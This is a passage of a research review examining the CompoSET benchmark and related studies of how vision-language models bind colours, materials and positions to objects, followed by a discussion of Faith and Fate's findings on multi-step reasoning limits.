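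*VisMin* (Awal, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2024) is the earlier test most like CompoSET, although Delisle and Perona leave it out of their comparison. Each of its 2,084 items changes one object, attribute, count or position in either a COCO photo or a generated scene. Items went through four rounds of checks, and at least four of five annotators had to approve an item in each round. Only 26% of the images passed the first round, mostly because the others looked unnatural. Models did fairly well on objects and attributes but scored below chance on positions. CompoSET adds busier scenes, more kinds of change and many versions of each scene.

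### From one scene to 22 foil images

CompoSET has 80 scenes and 1,776 foil images, about 22 per scene. One scene is a sculpture garden with a wooden display cart, on which stand a terracotta pot and a red metal tin. The items about the tin took six steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a description of the scene, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew it.
2. Claude compared the picture with the description and corrected any mistakes in the description.
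3. Claude listed single changes that the scene allowed, such as turning the tin blue.
4. The image model redrew the picture with a blue tin, under instructions to leave everything else as it was.
5. One of the authors compared the two pictures and captions and decided whether to keep them.
6. Claude wrote two longer versions of each caption.

The short captions are "a red metal tin" and "a blue metal tin". The medium ones add that the tin is on the right side of the cart, and the long ones also mention the garden and the pot. A model scores both pictures against both captions, as in Winoground, once for each caption length.

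Twelve of the 16 kinds of change modify one thing, such as a colour, a count or a person's pose. The other four swap something between two objects or people. For example, a red tin and a blue bottle become a blue tin and a red bottle.

The reviewer rejected 511 of 2,287 foil images (22.4%), including 41% of those meant to remove an object. Delisle and Perona then had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for unintended changes in 300 of the remaining pairs and inspected every pair it flagged. They confirmed unintended changes in only two of the 300 pairs (0.67%).

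That figure is probably too low, because nobody checked the pairs that Gemini 2.5 Flash did not flag, and the model is not very good at this task. *VDiff-Bench* (Wan, Zheng and Chang, 2026) gave models pairs of similar images and four statements about how they differed. When the difference was an added or removed object, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the right statement only 44.8% of the time. In *RePair* (2026), which also edits images and captions to make hard pairs, 60 of 800 edits were not clearly valid, and in 21 of those the image editor had rebuilt the scene. Still, an error rate of a few percent could not account for scores as low as CompoSET's.

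### How the dual encoders did

All 22 dual encoders had group scores below the chance level of 16.7%. The best, a version of SigLIP 2 called SO400M, scored 13.9% (95% confidence interval: 12.4% to 15.5%, allowing for the fact that many items share a scene). These are the group scores of five of the models on CompoSET and on earlier tests with the same chance level:

| Model | CompoSET | Winoground | What's Up | BiVLC | ColorSwap | MMVP |
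|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 4.4% | 7.5% | 2.2% | 47.2% | 8.7% | 8.1% |
| NegCLIP | 7.0% | 8.0% | 4.1% | 55.3% | 14.0% | 12.6% |
| SigLIP B/16 | 10.2% | 10.2% | 1.6% | 59.6% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
| DreamLIP | 13.7% | 11.5% | 5.4% | 53.9% | 61.0% | 16.3% |
| SigLIP 2 SO400M | 13.9% | 15.2% | 4.2% | 49.5% | 39.7% | 31.1% |

Delisle and Perona conclude that dual encoders' recent progress is "likely an artifact of benchmark design", since scores fall sharply when the scene stays the same. The table doesn't support this very well, because the encoders score about as badly on Winoground, where the photos differ in almost everything, as they do on CompoSET. Using different scenes therefore isn't enough to make a test easy.

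Near-identical images don't make a test impossible either. In a side experiment, Kamath and colleagues took objects from their What's Up photos and recoloured them red, yellow, green or blue. Four CLIP models picked the caption with the right colour every time.

The gap between BiVLC and CompoSET has other likely causes. About 41% of BiVLC's items replace one object with another, compared with 6% of CompoSET's, and CLIP-like models are good at detecting this kind of change. CompoSET's scenes are also more crowded. An object detector found an average of 20.7 objects per image, compared with 6.1 in BiVLC, so a single image vector has to represent the changed object along with many others.

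### Changing a colour and swapping two

CompoSET's most useful results come from comparing kinds of change, because the scenes stay the same. These are group scores averaged over the three caption lengths:

| Change | Items | CLIP ViT-B/32 | DreamLIP | SigLIP 2 SO400M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change an action | 101 | 7.9% | 17.5% | 48.8% |
| Change a colour | 206 | 20.4% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| Replace an object | 101 | 5.9% | 8.3% | 29.7% |
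| Change a material | 161 | 1.7% | 12.2% | 13.7% |
| Change a count | 100 | 1.7% | 3.3% | 5.3% |
| Remove an object | 104 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Move an object | 99 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Swap two colours | 104 | 2.2% | 18.6% | 3.5% |
| Swap two materials | 101 | 0.0% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Swap two positions | 100 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

Across all 22 encoders, scores ranged from 17% to 52% when one colour changed. When two colours swapped places, 21 of the 22 scored 5.8% or less. A swap leaves both colours in the picture, so detecting them doesn't help. Materials show the same pattern, with lower scores. This is good evidence that dual encoders are much worse at binding a colour to its object than at detecting the colour.

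The size of the change can't explain why some items are harder than others. Colour changes are among the easiest items even though they affect only about 3–5% of the pixels. Moving an object affects about 15%, yet almost no encoder ever passes those items.

The overall average is harder to interpret, because some of the lowest scores have little to do with combining parts. Removing an object mostly tests whether a model can detect an absence and match it to a caption such as "no glass bottle", and dual encoders are known to handle negation badly. SigLIP 2 SO400M also scored 1.0% when an object changed from opaque to transparent or the reverse. A below-chance average on CompoSET therefore reflects several weaknesses, and this model scores well above chance on colours, actions and objects.

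People might fail some of these items too. Delisle and Perona report no human score, and they warn Claude in their instructions that a change from a ceramic plate to a metal one is hard to see. A score from people who had not helped make the test would show how much models could improve on each kind of change.

DreamLIP is the exception on colour swaps, scoring about chance at 18.6%. Its developers trained it on 30 million images with detailed captions from a generative model, matching each image to several short pieces of its caption. Short phrases also worked well for C2LIP, the model trained without false captions. But DreamLIP scores 3.0% or less on swaps of materials, positions or roles, so it seems to have learned something specific to colours rather than a general way of binding.

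NegCLIP scores 7.0%, up from 4.4% for CLIP ViT-B/32, the model it started from. Delisle and Perona instead compare it with a CLIP model trained on two billion image-text pairs, which scores 7.8%, and conclude that training on false captions does not carry over to foil images. The comparison with ViT-B/32 is fairer, and it makes NegCLIP's result less disappointing than the paper suggests. NegCLIP's largest gain was on changed colours, from 20.4% to 30.6%, while on swapped colours it rose only from 2.2% to 3.2%. As on SugarCrepe, some of the gain may come simply from the extra training on COCO.

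Longer captions lowered most encoders' scores by two or three points. SigLIP 2 SO400M fell from 14.6% with short captions to 12.4% with long ones, while DreamLIP stayed between 13.1% and 14.2%. The long captions fit within CLIP's limit of 77 tokens, so the models received all of the text. Scores fell mainly in the easier categories, such as changed colours and actions. But the long captions also mention more objects, so, as in SCoDA, it is unclear whether the length or the extra objects lowered the scores.

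Having 22 foil images per scene helps to separate hard scenes from hard changes, which a test with one foil per scene can't do. Most encoders did poorly on the same 17 scenes across the different changes. In other scenes, they handled some changes easily and failed on others, and the kind of change was a poor predictor of which ones they failed on. A colour change could be easy in one scene and hard in another, possibly because the object was larger or stood out more in the first.

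### Do encoders prefer the wrong colours?

Delisle and Perona take the scores under 6% on colour swaps as a sign that encoders systematically prefer the wrong assignment, but a group score alone can't show that. It would also be a strange finding, because a model would have to keep good track of which colour belonged to which object to be wrong so consistently.

A simpler explanation is that the encoders barely represent the assignment. A pure bag-of-words model would give both captions the same score with any picture, so every comparison between captions would be a tie. Ties count as failures, so the group score would be zero.

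Real encoders give the two captions slightly different vectors, so small preferences decide the outcome. Here is a colour swap with invented scores:

| | "a red tin and a blue bottle" | "a blue tin and a red bottle" |
|---|---|---|
| Picture 1: red tin, blue bottle | 0.300 | 0.306 |
| Picture 2: blue tin, red bottle | 0.298 | 0.308 |

The correct pairing has the higher total, 0.608 against 0.604, and each caption scores higher with its own picture. The item still counts as a failure because the second caption scores higher than the first on both pictures.

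Near-identical pictures make this kind of failure more likely. If i₁ and i₂ are the pictures' vectors and c₁ and c₂ the captions' vectors, all scaled to length 1, the three effects from the dispute over Winoground's scoring are:

pairing effect: g = (i₁ − i₂) · (c₁ − c₂) / 4
image effect: a = (i₁ − i₂) · (c₁ + c₂) / 4
caption effect: b = (i₁ + i₂) · (c₁ − c₂) / 4

Halving the difference between the pictures, i₁ − i₂, halves the pairing and image effects but leaves the caption effect about the same. The text score requires the pairing effect to exceed the caption effect, while the image score requires the pairing effect to exceed the image effect, which is also halved. Choosing the right caption should therefore be harder than choosing the right picture in CompoSET.

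Consistent with this, all 22 encoders did better at choosing pictures than captions, and the best had an image score of 29.6% and a text score of 24.5%. On BiVLC, where the two images differ a lot, CLIP did better at choosing captions, with a text score of 75.8% and an image score of 52.4%.

An encoder with no preference for either pairing could easily score below 6%. Suppose its pairing effect and caption effect are independent and normally distributed around zero, and the caption effect is typically ten times as large. The text score is then arctan(1/10)/π, or 3.2%, and the group score can't be higher. If the caption effect is typically only four times as large, the text score is 7.8%.

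ColorSwap and MMVP give another reason for doubt, because SigLIP-B16 had low group scores on both but usually gave the correct pairing the higher total. On ColorSwap, Zhu and colleagues measured a group score of 30.3%, but the correct pairing had the higher total in 88.0% of items. On MMVP, the figures were 23.0% and 81.5%.

CompoSET's crowded scenes could still be different. To find out, one would have to count how often the correct pairing has the higher total. This should not be hard, because the data and code are public and a single graphics card ran all 22 encoders on every benchmark in six or seven hours.

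### Generative models and the order of the answers

Delisle and Perona also tested six generative models on 200 of the items. They had to score the three open models by the likelihood of each caption, a method that works badly for choosing between images. They asked the three closed models to choose between two captions for a picture, or two pictures for a caption.

| Model | Group | Text | Image |
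|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.5% | 71.5% | 47.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.0% | 46.5% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0% | 64.5% | 16.0% |
| BLIP-2 | 2.5% | 5.0% | 11.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | 1.5% | 30.5% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 0.5% | 36.5% | 0.5% |

Chance is 6.25% or less when a model makes four separate choices, as GPT-4V did on Winoground, and all three closed models scored above that. Gemini's 12.0% and Haiku's 13.0% are below 16.7%, but that is the chance level for graded scores.

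Gemini's group score is low mostly because it did poorly at choosing between pictures. Given one picture, it picked the right caption for both members of a pair 64.5% of the time, so it could usually tell whether the tin was red or blue. Given two pictures, it tended to choose the first, while Haiku tended to choose the second. Asking each question in both orders keeps this bias from favouring the right answer, but it doesn't show how the model might have answered without the bias.

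Such preferences are common. Zhang (2026) tested seven vision-language models in *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* and found that reversing the list of options changed between 3.5% and 36% of answers on most datasets, and 30–45% on MMMU's university-level questions. Averaging over several orders made the answers more stable but did not make every family of models more accurate. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model that had to name only its choice picked the first of several images in 44.8% of calls, compared with the 27.8% expected if its choices were evenly spread. In a separate test that replaced the labels A, B, C and D with arbitrary codes, it picked the first image in 51.8% of calls, so a preference for the letter A can't explain its bias toward the first image.

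Showing a generative model one picture at a time avoids the problem. Miranda and colleagues did this on BiVLC with VQAScore, the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether a picture matches a caption. Their largest model scored 86.2% on text, 81.9% on image and 76.5% on group. The same method might raise Gemini's and Haiku's image scores on CompoSET considerably, if their makers gave access to the probabilities.

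Sonnet's 42.5% is about three times the best dual encoder's score, although with 200 items its true score could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 49%. Sonnet also wrote the captions and corrected them using its own interpretation of the original pictures, which may have given it an advantage. Haiku, made by the same company, scored 13.0%, so sharing a developer with the caption writer was clearly not enough to score well.

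Delisle and Perona did not test the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do much better. On VDiff-Bench, Wan and colleagues measured 65.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 84.4% for GPT-5.4, 88.8% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 89.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On differences in position, Gemini 3.5 Flash got 88.0%, up from 57.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Added and removed objects were still the hardest category for the best models, with a top score of 79.6%. Choosing one of four statements, as in VDiff-Bench, is easier than passing a CompoSET item, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they show that newer models are much better at comparing two similar pictures.

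*MinCU* (Mu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores for some of the same models on 2,000 pairs of pictures that differ by a single edit. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 42.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 19.6%. An answer counted only if the model described the change, named the object and drew sufficiently accurate boxes around it in the pictures. The descriptions were mostly close to the reference ones, so inaccurate boxes probably caused many of the failures. Ordinary fine-tuning on about 8,000 examples raised the score of a model with 2 billion parameters from 13.3% to 72.8%, well above Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

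## Binding errors in scenes with several objects

On CompoSET, dual encoders often detected a changed colour but almost never passed when two objects swapped colours. People make a similar mistake. The psychologist Anne Treisman proposed that human vision registers features such as colour and shape separately, and that attention then joins them, one object at a time. People who lack the time or attention for this may report a red square after seeing a green square and a red circle. Psychologists call such errors illusory conjunctions, and the binding problem is the question of how a brain or a model avoids them.

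### Adding features loses the pairing

Suppose a model has one vector for each colour and each shape, and represents a scene by adding the vectors of everything in it:

(red + square) + (blue + circle) = (blue + square) + (red + circle)

The two sums are identical, just like the sets of features in Fodor and Pylyshyn's example of John, Mary, Bill and Sally.

A model could instead use a separate vector for each combination, such as "red square". The two scenes would then get different sums, but the model would need many more vectors and would have none for a combination it had never seen, such as a purple star. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane et al., 2024) describes a trade-off in which sharing vectors lets a model generalise to new combinations but causes interference when a scene has several objects.

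A model might avoid the trade-off by using a rule to calculate the vector for each combination. For example, single numbers can stand in for vectors, with red as 2, blue as 3, square as 1 and circle as 5. Adding all four numbers gives 11 both for a red square and blue circle and for a blue square and red circle. Multiplying each object's colour by its shape before adding gives 2 × 1 + 3 × 5 = 17 for the first scene but 3 × 1 + 2 × 5 = 13 for the second. The model could apply the same rule to combinations it has never seen.

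### Search, counting and description

Campbell and colleagues tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on tasks from psychology. In an easy search, the model had to say whether a picture full of red circles contained anything green. In a hard one, it had to say whether there was a green L among red Ls and green Ts. The hard search requires binding, because even pictures without a green L contain both green letters and Ls. Each picture had 4 to 50 distractors, and half also had a target.

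The models made no mistakes in the easy search, however many objects there were. In the hard search, their accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number grew. Crowding alone can't explain the drop, since the easy pictures were just as crowded.

The same models counted up to five objects well but did much worse with six or more. They did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference too, but the counting results are weaker evidence about binding, because a model cannot assign a colour to the wrong shape when every object is a red square. The instructions also told the models to describe each object before giving the total, and a model could easily lose its place in a list of identical descriptions.

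For the description task, Campbell and colleagues counted the sets of three objects in each scene that could produce an illusory conjunction. For example, a model shown a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle may mix up their features and report a yellow X. The models made the most errors in the scenes with the most such sets. However, the researchers varied the number of sets by varying how many different colours and shapes a scene had, so these scenes also contained objects that were more alike in general. They measured errors by the number of edits needed to correct the description, which doesn't separate mixed-up features from other mistakes.

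Splitting a picture into separate images often helped. In one task, the model saw three pairs of objects and had to decide which of the last two pairs matched the first in whether the objects shared a colour and whether they shared a shape. GPT-4V listed all the features correctly in 85% of trials when the pairs were in one image and in every trial when each pair had its own image. Its matching accuracy rose from 91% to 99%. Gemini Ultra 1.5 listed all the features correctly either way but matched the pairs correctly in only 56% of trials with one image and 60% with three, so its errors probably came from comparing relations.

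### Position as an index

Generative models often bind features correctly. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) investigates how Qwen2-VL-7B does this. The model was shown six coloured shapes with a caption describing five of them, and had to describe the sixth.

Around layer 19, the model's internal vector at the end of the caption mainly reflected where the missing object was. From about layer 23, it mainly reflected the object's colour and shape. The model seems to work out the position first and then use it as an index to look up the features. Such an index works for any object, much as a variable in a program can hold any value.

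These measurements are correlational, so Assouel and colleagues also intervened in the network. They gave the model a picture of two objects, A and B, with a caption that described A and left B for the model to describe. They then ran the model on a second picture, with A and B swapped, and copied the output of individual attention heads from that run into the first. (Attention heads move information between positions in a network's input.) If a head carries B's position, copying its output should direct the model to A's location in the first picture. Copying heads in layers 18 to 21 did push the model towards naming A's colour.

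In another experiment, the researchers asked the model for the colour of one of four shapes in a grid and swapped the position information of that shape with that of another. When they swapped it in layers 21 to 28, the model gave the other shape's colour 93% to 99% of the time, depending on the pair of positions. Swapping it in earlier layers had far less effect. This is good causal evidence that the model uses position to bind features.

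The index is less reliable when objects share features. Assouel and colleagues compared 3×3 grids in which each of the nine objects had its own colour and shape with grids in which the objects shared three colours and three shapes. They found weaker position information in the second set and tried to repair it by replacing the vector at the end of the text, at layer 18, with an average from the first set, using only trials in which the missing object was in the same place.

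| Grid | Varied objects | Shared features | Shared features, vector replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4×4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy, so poor position information probably causes some of the errors. But the new vector contains the correct position, which is part of the answer, so the replacement might also have helped on the varied 4×4 grids, where the model was wrong 21% of the time. If it helped there just as much, the problem would not be specific to shared features. Assouel and colleagues say they don't know why the index gets worse, and they studied only one model.

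### Overlapping vectors and misplaced attention

Models may make binding errors because they represent similar objects with similar vectors. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, tested this idea on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL2.5-8B and Gemma 3 12B. To get a vector for "red", they averaged a model's internal vectors for red shapes and subtracted the average of all its vectors.

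They then checked whether the models use these vectors. If r and b are the vectors for red and blue, scaled to length 1, and h is the model's vector for one patch of a picture, the intervention is:

h′ = h − (h · r) r + (h · r) b

This edit removes the patch's red vector and adds the blue vector in the same amount. After the edit, Qwen described a red rose as blue. Across 60 photographs and six colours, the models named the new colour 84.7% to 95.7% of the time, so the vectors causally affect which colour the models name.

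Vectors taken from probes trained to detect a colour worked much less well. They changed the answer only 3.7% of the time in Qwen and Gemma, but 61.1% of the time in InternVL. A probe can evidently detect a colour using a direction that has little influence on the model's answers, as Millière and Rathkopf warned.

Savietto and colleagues also made vectors for 36 combinations of colour and shape. Combinations that shared a colour or a shape had more similar vectors than those that shared neither, as expected if the models reuse the same features. In a search task with up to 40 shapes, accuracy fell as the vector of the most similar distractor got closer to the target's. When the target was present, the models sometimes missed it, and the correlation between similarity and accuracy was between −0.90 and −0.97. When it was absent, they sometimes reported objects that weren't there, and the correlation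 was between −0.69 and −0.88.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Each compares averages over groups of trials, which hides the variation within a group. Pictures with more objects are also more likely to contain a close match to the target, so crowding may explain part of the pattern. Since the similarity of two vectors depends largely on whether the objects share a feature, the result also partly repeats what Campbell and colleagues had found. To show that overlap causes the errors, researchers would have to push the vectors apart inside a model and see whether its searches improved.

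Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, measured where Qwen2.5-VL-7B directs its attention during a search. Each picture had a target and 49 distractors, about a third of which shared its colour, a third its shape and a third neither. The model attended more to distractors that shared a feature with the target. The researchers conclude that interference from these distractors causes binding errors, but in this experiment they measured attention without changing it. Some of this attention may be a normal part of searching, since checking green objects and Ts is a reasonable way to find a green T.

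### Pointing at objects one by one

If shared features interfere when a model handles many objects at once, handling the objects one at a time, as attention does in Treisman's account, should help. Some models already do something like this. Molmo-7B's developers trained it to write down the coordinates of each object, for example before giving a count. Haputhanthri and colleagues found that the model's internal attention moves from object to object as it writes the coordinates, although the developers hadn't trained the attention directly.

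One experiment tested whether attention determines what the model writes by replacing its attention map for one object with its map for another. This made the model more likely to write the second object's coordinates, with the strongest effect in layer 19. Moving its attention ahead to a later object made the model continue from there and skip the objects in between. But moving its attention back to an object it had already counted did not make it start again from that point, so the model seems to keep some record of its progress.

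They then trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 search pictures, each with 50 coloured letters. One version answered directly, and the other first wrote the position, shape and colour of each letter. The training pictures never had more than one target. Both versions were nearly perfect on new pictures with one target, even though the target's combination of colour and letter was new. With more targets, which should make the search easier, only the version that described the letters first stayed accurate.

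The direct version may have learned to look for an odd one out, such as a single green L among red Ls and green Ts. When there are 30 green Ls, they no longer stand out. The model's failure shows that it had not learned to search for a particular combination of color and shape, which supports the idea that binding many objects at once is hard to learn.

The counting results are harder to interpret. After training on pictures with up to 10 objects, the direct version's accuracy fell to 0% on pictures with more. A model that has only given answers up to 10 could score zero by never giving a higher answer. The pointing version numbers its points as it goes, so the last number is the answer. But the numbering can't be the whole explanation, because Haputhanthri and colleagues also tried numbered lists with dots instead of coordinates, and lists with the coordinates after each description, and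 both worked less well than putting the coordinates first. With real photographs, pointing still helped on larger counts, but both versions struggled even with counts in the range they had trained on.

### How much of the pairing fits in one vector

A dual encoder can't check the objects one by one, because its image vector is fixed before the caption arrives. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information such a vector holds about which features belong together.

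Their pictures each contain 18 objects from a set of 64 combinations of colour and shape. Specifying which combinations are present takes 39.9 bits, which amounts to choosing one of about a trillion equally likely scenes. The researchers trained probes to predict the combinations from a network's vectors. The binding information in a vector is the reduction in uncertainty that it brings:

binding information = H(O) − H(O | Z)

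H(O) is the uncertainty about which objects are present, 39.9 bits, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once the vector Z is known. For the summary vector of DINOv2-Large, an image network trained without captions, the best probe left 20.6 bits, so it recovered slightly less than half of the information.

| Vectors and probe | Binding information recovered | Share recovered beyond what the features reveal |
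|---|---|---|
| Summary vector, linear probe | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary vector, quadratic probe | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Summary vector, deep network | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| Vectors for all image patches, attention probe | 92.2% | 94.1% |

The last column excludes what one could infer from knowing only which colours and shapes are present. Huang and colleagues report the same measure on a simpler set of pictures for two versions of CLIP, using its summary vector together with the average of its patch vectors. They recovered 47.7% from one version and 56.4% from another that takes larger images, compared with 41.8% from DINOv2.

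These figures are minimum estimates, since a better probe might recover more. They also measure only what a probe can extract, not what the network uses. The linear probe is the most relevant one for dual encoders, because the cosine for a given caption is a linear function of the normalized image vector. But Huang and colleagues report the linear result only for DINOv2, in pictures far more crowded than most benchmark photos.

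### Matching the image and text vectors

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* used linear probes to read the colour of a particular shape from CLIP's vectors for CLEVR scenes. With two objects in the scene, the probes were right 96% of the time with image vectors and 100% with text vectors, compared with 12% for guessing among eight colours. Yet CLIP chose the correct caption over one with the colours swapped only 58% of the time. With many objects in the scene, the image probes' accuracy fell to around 60%.

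The comparison with 12% is too generous, because a probe that knows which two colours are present can guess between them and be right half the time. Even with encoders trained to recognise features without linking them to objects, probes scored 66% on the image vectors and 85% on the text vectors.

Better evidence comes from LABCLIP, which multiplies CLIP's text vectors by a learned matrix and leaves CLIP itself unchanged. It raised accuracy on the CLEVR choice from 58% to 95%. Multiplying a vector by a fixed matrix can't restore information the vector has lost, so the text vectors must already have contained the pairing. The image and text networks each seem to encode it, but in directions that don't match. LABCLIP also raised accuracy on SugarCrepe's swapped captions from 62% to 74% after training on COCO, and to 68% after training on photos from a source the test doesn't use.

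This is consistent with the difficulty Kamath, Hessel and Chang had in reconstructing captions from CLIP's text vectors, because reconstructing an exact caption takes far more information than identifying the colour of one shape.

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, offer an explanation for the mismatch. They found that CLIP's vector for a scene with two objects is close to the sum of a vector for each object. Subtracting the vector for a red cube and adding the one for a blue cube gives a result that almost always matches the edited scene better than any other. In one set of pictures, the object vectors account for 84% of the variation between image vectors, while vectors for the separate features, added without regard to which features belong to the same object, account for 71%. The part of the vector that records the pairing is therefore fairly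 small.

When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the separate features from the image vectors, the probes' accuracy at identifying the objects fell from 96% to 85%. When they subtracted the object vectors, it fell to 1%. The probes therefore rely mainly on the object vectors, but this doesn't show what CLIP uses to match captions. Even with an untrained image network, probes identified the objects 71% of the time.

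The researchers also looked for a rule that turns a colour and a shape into CLIP's vector for the object. They trained small networks to predict the vectors of whole scenes, then tested them on combinations left out of training. The predicted vectors usually contained the right features (over 80% in most conditions), but for CLIP's image network they identified the right objects at most 20% of the time. CLIP seems to have learned something specific to each combination, and there is no obvious reason why its image and text networks would produce matching vectors for a combination that neither has seen. Similarly, Lewis and colleagues (2024) found that CLIP had difficulty binding concepts in new combinations in scenes with two objects.

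If so, CLIP has the drawbacks of both kinds of code. Shared features make up most of its vectors and interfere with each other, while the part that records the pairing doesn't generalise well. These small networks could have missed a simple rule, although two other prediction methods gave similar results.

### Can a single vector bind at all?

*Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that more training can't fix CLIP's binding errors. It presents a proof that if a CLIP-like model represents the basic content of pictures correctly and compares vectors by cosine similarity, it can't also represent attribute binding, spatial relations or negation correctly.

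The proof begins with the best place to put the vector v for a picture of two objects, x₁ and x₂. It should be close to the vectors of these two objects and far from those of all the others, so Kang and colleagues choose the v of length 1 that maximises

v · x₁ + v · x₂ − (v · x₃ + … + v · xₘ)

If the vectors of all m objects add up to roughly zero, this expression is about 2v · (x₁ + x₂), so the best scene vector v points in the direction of x₁ + x₂. If each object's vector is also just a colour vector plus a shape vector, swapping the two objects' colours doesn't change this sum, and both scenes get the same vector.

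The weak point is the step to the best possible v. Kang and colleagues' starting condition only requires objects in the picture to score higher than absent ones. Suppose the two objects present score 0.70 and all others score 0.10 or less. Adding a small component to v that records the pairing would change the scores slightly but keep their order, so the ordering alone doesn't force v to be an exact sum.

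Uselis and colleagues dispute the conclusion with an experiment. They trained small dual encoders from scratch on artificial scenes with up to two objects and tested them only on objects whose combinations of features had not appeared in training. The encoders had to score the objects in a scene above objects made by swapping their features. With 400 possible objects, the encoders did this well only if about half of the objects had appeared in training. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was usually enough. With 125,000, the largest set, accuracy rose from below chance to nearly perfect as the share of objects used in training rose from 30% to 40%.

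These encoders could recognise both separate features and whole objects by cosine similarity, so a single vector can support binding, at least for two objects. Among about 500 such models, those that generalised best also had vectors that best fitted a formula that multiplies features, as in the example with numbers. This is a correlation, but it suggests how a model might avoid the trade-off between interference and generalisation. When Uselis and colleagues applied the same formula to CLIP, the formula captured the features but almost none of the pairings.

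The experiment does not cover spatial relations or negation. Most of the scenes were lists of symbols instead of pictures, although the researchers report similar results for encoders trained on pixels. As a remedy, Kang and colleagues propose comparing every word with every patch of the image and having a small network turn the comparisons into a score. This improved results on several benchmarks, which fits Huang and colleagues' finding that the patch vectors contain much more binding information than the summary.

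### Present but fragile

These experiments suggest that the models have some compositional structure. Exchanging two position indices causes Qwen2-VL-7B to name the wrong object's colour, and changing Molmo-7B's attention causes it to write different coordinates. LABCLIP's success also shows that CLIP's vectors contain attribute-object pairings that its own matching does not use.

Flaws in the captions cannot explain the failures either, since the shapes in these scenes are equally plausible in any colour. It is still unclear why shared features reduce accuracy so much. Overlapping vectors and misplaced attention are both reasonable explanations, but the evidence that they cause the errors is still correlational. Overlapping vectors might also explain why each extra attribute in SCoDA's captions makes the others harder to judge, though nobody has tested that by changing the vectors either.

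## Faith and Fate and The Illusion of Thinking: puzzles that grow in size

Models make more binding errors as a scene fills up with objects that share features. Problems in text can grow in a different way, by needing more steps, each of which uses the results of earlier ones. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) drew such problems as computation graphs, which show every intermediate result and what it depends on. One of their examples is 7 × 49:

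1. Multiply 7 by 9 to get 63.
2. Keep the 3 as the last digit and carry the 6.
3. Multiply 7 by 4 to get 28.
4. Add the carried 6 to get 34.
5. Join 34 and 3 to get 343.

Each number in the graph is a point, with arrows coming from the numbers used to compute it. The depth of the graph is the length of the longest path from an input digit to the answer. Here that path is 9 → 63 → 6 → 34 → 343, so the depth is four. For 17 × 49, the graph also needs a branch for the 1, which gives 490, and a final addition, 343 + 490 = 833. Longer numbers add more branches, so the model has to keep track of more results at once.

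The other two tasks are just as easy to enlarge. In Einstein's puzzle, the model uses clues about a row of houses to work out who lives in each one, which pet they keep and so on. In the third task, the model gets a list of whole numbers from −5 to 5 and has to find the selection with the highest sum, without choosing two numbers that are next to each other in the list. For the list 4, 5, 4, the answer is the two 4s, so always taking the largest number doesn't work. Programmers solve this kind of problem with dynamic programming, which builds the answer from the answers for shorter lists.

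On all three tasks, accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the smallest problems to nearly zero on the largest. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and ChatGPT got 55%. *Limits of Deep Learning* (Zubić, Soldá and colleagues, 2024) reported about 27% for GPT-4 on four-digit by three-digit multiplications. These scores are outdated because the models had no special training in reasoning at length before answering.

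### Training on the answers and on the steps

To test whether the models had seen too few examples, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, 142,000 number lists and 41,000 logic puzzles, all up to a certain size. It then solved nearly all new problems of those sizes, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones.

The researchers also trained GPT-3 on worked solutions that showed every step of the graph. Multiplying longer numbers takes more of the same steps, so a model that had learned the steps as rules should have been able to solve somewhat larger problems. GPT-3 was again almost perfect within the range of its training but failed completely outside that range. For multiplication, the researchers kept training long after the scores had levelled off, which cost $50,000 for plain answers and $40,000 for worked solutions, but the results on larger problems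 did not improve.

This was good evidence that GPT-3 had not learned a general procedure for multiplication. It was weaker evidence that GPT-3 had learned no rules at all, because the model might have learned the individual steps but been unable to line up more digits than it was trained on.

### Fragments of familiar calculations

Dziri and colleagues think the models were matching fragments of calculations from their training data. For each intermediate result in a test problem, the researchers counted how often the full calculation leading to it appeared in that data. In the multiplication and number-list problems, these calculations appeared much more often for problems the model got right than for those it got wrong.

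That is only a correlation, and practice could also explain it. Most people who know how to multiply are still more reliable on 5 × 5 than on 7 × 8. A model that had learned the general method could do best on the steps it had seen most often.

When the model multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size missing from its training, 82.3% of its correct final answers came after working that contained at least one error. Wrong working should usually lead to a wrong answer, so the model must often have found the answer some other way, perhaps from memory.

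Models also learned shortcuts for parts of an answer. The last digit of 17 × 49 depends only on the 7 and the 9, so a model can get that digit right without carrying anything. An answer with some correct digits is therefore poor evidence that the model did part of the calculation.

### How small errors multiply

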